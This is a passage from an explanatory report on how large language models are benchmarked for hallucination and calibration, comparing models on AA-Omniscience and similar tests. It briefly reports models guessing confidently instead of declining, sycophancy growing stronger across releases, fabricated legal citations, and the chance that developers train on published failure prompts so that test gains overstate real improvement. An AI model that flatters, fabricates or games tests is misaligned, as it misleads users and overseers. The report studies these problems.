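| False answers as a share of | 57% accuracy, 86% rate | 45% accuracy, 4.2% rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 37% | 2.3% |
| Questions the model answered | 39% | 4.9% |
| Questions it did not get right | 86% | 4.2% |

Voss's article gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which overstates its errors. The same misreading would more than double GPT-5.5's apparent error rate.

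The rate can also rise when a model gives no more false answers than before. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 200 wrong and declines 200. Its rate is 50%, because it gave false answers to 200 of the 400 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 100 of the questions it declined, it still gives 200 false answers, but its rate rises to 67% (200 of 300).

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers both AA-Omniscience and the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model leaderboard, which counts a different kind of error by checking summaries against the documents they summarize. A model's percentage on one is a poor guide to its percentage on the other.

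### The leading models in late 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is 12 of the 21 points it didn't get right, or a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. (Both published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.)

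OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Fable 5.2 in accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest rates, at about 4% each.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) reported in *AA-Omniscience* that the two most accurate models in late 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4, each answered 39% of the questions correctly. The numbers of false answers in the table are calculated from the accuracy and the rate.

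| Model | Version of the test | Right | Hallucination rate | False answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 39% | 81% | 494 |
| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 64% | 390 |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 86% | 370 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2% | 72.6% | 238 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 120 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 | below 79% | 59% | more than 120 |
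| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | at least 45% | 4.2% | at most 23 |

For the new version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous ones, and net scores fell by an average of only 2 points.

The best model of late 2026, Fable 5.2, gives about a quarter as many false answers as GPT-5 did a year earlier. Most of this improvement comes from answering more questions correctly. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right. At that rate, a model with Fable 5.2's accuracy would give 170 false answers per 1,000 questions, compared with 494 for GPT-5 and 120 for Fable 5.2. When Fable 5.2 doesn't have the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than not.

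Gemini 4 Carbon behaves very differently from Fable 5.2, and which is preferable depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and Gemini's accuracy is 45%, Fable 5.2 scores higher as long as a wrong answer loses less than about 3.5 points. At that penalty, a model should answer only when it is at least 78% sure. If Gemini's accuracy is above 45%, it overtakes Fable 5.2 at a lower penalty.

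These figures do not directly measure confidence. The test sorts answers into right, partly right, wrong and not attempted, and has no separate category for wrong answers that the model labels as guesses. A high rate shows that a model seldom declines to answer, but some of its false answers may include a warning that the model is unsure.

### Whether knowledge and restraint rise together

Larger models tend to know more. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that size and accuracy on this test were strongly related among models with downloadable weights. A model's tendency to decline when it doesn't know the answer does not follow size in the same way. The June blog post gives rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and 28% for GLM-5.2 (753 billion). It concludes that training on large volumes of factual text teaches a model to always give an answer. Two models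 from different companies are far too little evidence for that, and Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models show that high accuracy can come with very different rates.

Comparing each model with its predecessor is more informative, because the two usually have more in common.

| Upgrade | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% to 55% | down 38 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 | up by roughly 8–10 points | 36% to 50% |
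| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.4% to 67.2% | 63.6% to 72.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | up 8 points | 60% to 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 67.2% to 79% | 72.6% to about 57% |

The two Gemini models are the clearest evidence that a model can become more restrained about answering without becoming more accurate. Artificial Analysis lists them with almost the same accuracy, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports the drop of 38 points. Together, these figures imply that the newer model gives over 160 fewer false answers per 1,000 questions than its predecessor.

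Anthropic's Opus models changed in the opposite direction. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5's net score on AA-Omniscience was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, although its hallucination rate was 14 points higher. If Opus 4.8's accuracy was between 40% and 60%, Opus 5's must have been about 8 to 10 points higher to produce both changes.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions. It gave about 18 more right answers per 1,000 questions than Fable 5, but also about 18 more false ones, so its net score stayed level. Fable 5 would have been slightly better for a user who minds a false answer more than a missing one.

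GPT-6.1 Sol (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*, 2026) and Fable 5.2 improved in both knowledge and restraint, but a developer can evidently raise either one without the other. This fits the earlier experiments in which changing only the score for "I don't know" greatly changed how often a model guessed.

Developers now have some incentive to both raise accuracy and reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues complained in 2025 that popular leaderboards gave no credit for declining to answer, but Artificial Analysis' main index now gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. If the hallucination component is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would add 0.18 points for accuracy and subtract 0.45 for hallucination, so guessing more would have lowered the index score.

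### Easy questions, long conversations and invented references

AA-Omniscience consists of hard questions with short answers, but models also make mistakes on easy ones. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, December 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model, which was not one of Google's, scored 92.4%. The standard is strict, since a model that makes one mistake in 1,000 attempts would answer a question correctly 100 times in a row only about 90% of the time. But such occasional mistakes are hard for users to anticipate, because nothing about the question suggests that the model might fail.

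Long conversations give a model more chances to add unsupported details. *HalluHard* (2026) is a benchmark for such conversations, with 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks follow-up questions, and a third judges the answers. The legal questions come mostly from an existing set and were chosen because they invite open-ended answers. In the programming conversations, the benchmark distinguishes errors in installing software, importing packages and calling functions. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, a program can detect the error, but a beginner may not.

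Invented references seem to have become much rarer. Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford selected 50 widely cited quirks of language models that researchers had described between late 2022 and late 2025. They gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The Russian article *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026) reports that the newest models hardly ever cited works that don't exist.

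Nearly half of the 50 quirks in the study had practically disappeared, after an average of about 16 months. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within a month and a half of the first description of that quirk, but a stereotyped way of describing Black women lasted more than three years. Three flaws grew stronger, including sycophancy. Raters may find it easier to recognize a fake reference than to resist an answer that agrees with them, which could explain this pattern, but the study did not test the cause.

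The decline in invented references also fits the theory of pretraining errors described earlier, which predicted few errors of this kind. However, the result may overstate the improvement, because developers can train on published prompts that make models fail, or on close variants. For example, one quirk Queen tested was counting the letters in "strawberry", and a model that gets this right may still miscount another word.

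The number of US court cases known to involve citations fabricated by AI has risen steeply, but this could happen even if each new model invented fewer references than the last. Voss reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 such cases by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations received sanctions of more than $110,000. The tracker counts cases, not errors per citation. More lawyers may be using AI, some of them with older models, and courts may be looking harder for fabrications.

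### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best model got 8% of the full set right, and models' stated confidence was far higher than their accuracy. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 got 59.1% right.

Such a rise in accuracy reduces expected calibration error (ECE) even if a model learns nothing about its own limits. A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.92 when it gets 8% of the answers right and 0.41 when it gets 59% right. A developer would need to report a measure such as AUROC as well as a falling ECE to show that self-knowledge had improved.

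Recent announcements tend to omit calibration. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, and published accuracy but no calibration error. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. It answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly but only 58% of the knowledge questions, while GPT-6 Astra answered 78% and 50%. Extra reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, so calibration matters most on knowledge questions.

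### Separating feedback from everything else

Companies usually change the pretraining data, size, reasoning time and post-training between models, and sometimes the search tools. The fall in false answers from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 is the combined result of such changes at two different companies. Neither that fall nor a rise such as the one from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 can be attributed to human feedback.

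Outsiders can isolate the effect of reasoning time by running the same model at several settings. Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 77% and a net score of 64 at high effort, compared with 79% and 67 at the maximum setting. This implies that it answered 13% of questions wrongly at high effort and 12% at maximum, for a hallucination rate of about 57% in both cases. Within rounding error, thinking longer helped the model answer more questions correctly but did not make it more likely to decline.

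The June blog post gave Fable 5 a hallucination rate of 48%, but in September Artificial Analysis gave 63.6%. Anthropic sends some requests flagged by its safety filters to an older model. In June, Artificial Analysis recorded this in about 8% of tasks, many of them scientific questions from tests such as AA-Omniscience. A change in that share could explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, a 15-point gap between two models may not mean much if the figures come from different dates.

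To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers need versions of one model saved before and after each training stage. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 and Ai2's Llama-based models, both covered earlier, made such comparisons possible for calibration. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) follows sycophancy from pretraining to post-training. It cites models including Ai2's Olmo and the Swiss model Apertus, whose published documentation includes its release stages. Running AA-Omniscience on each saved stage of a model like these would show at which stage it starts to guess more or less often on questions it can't answer correctly.
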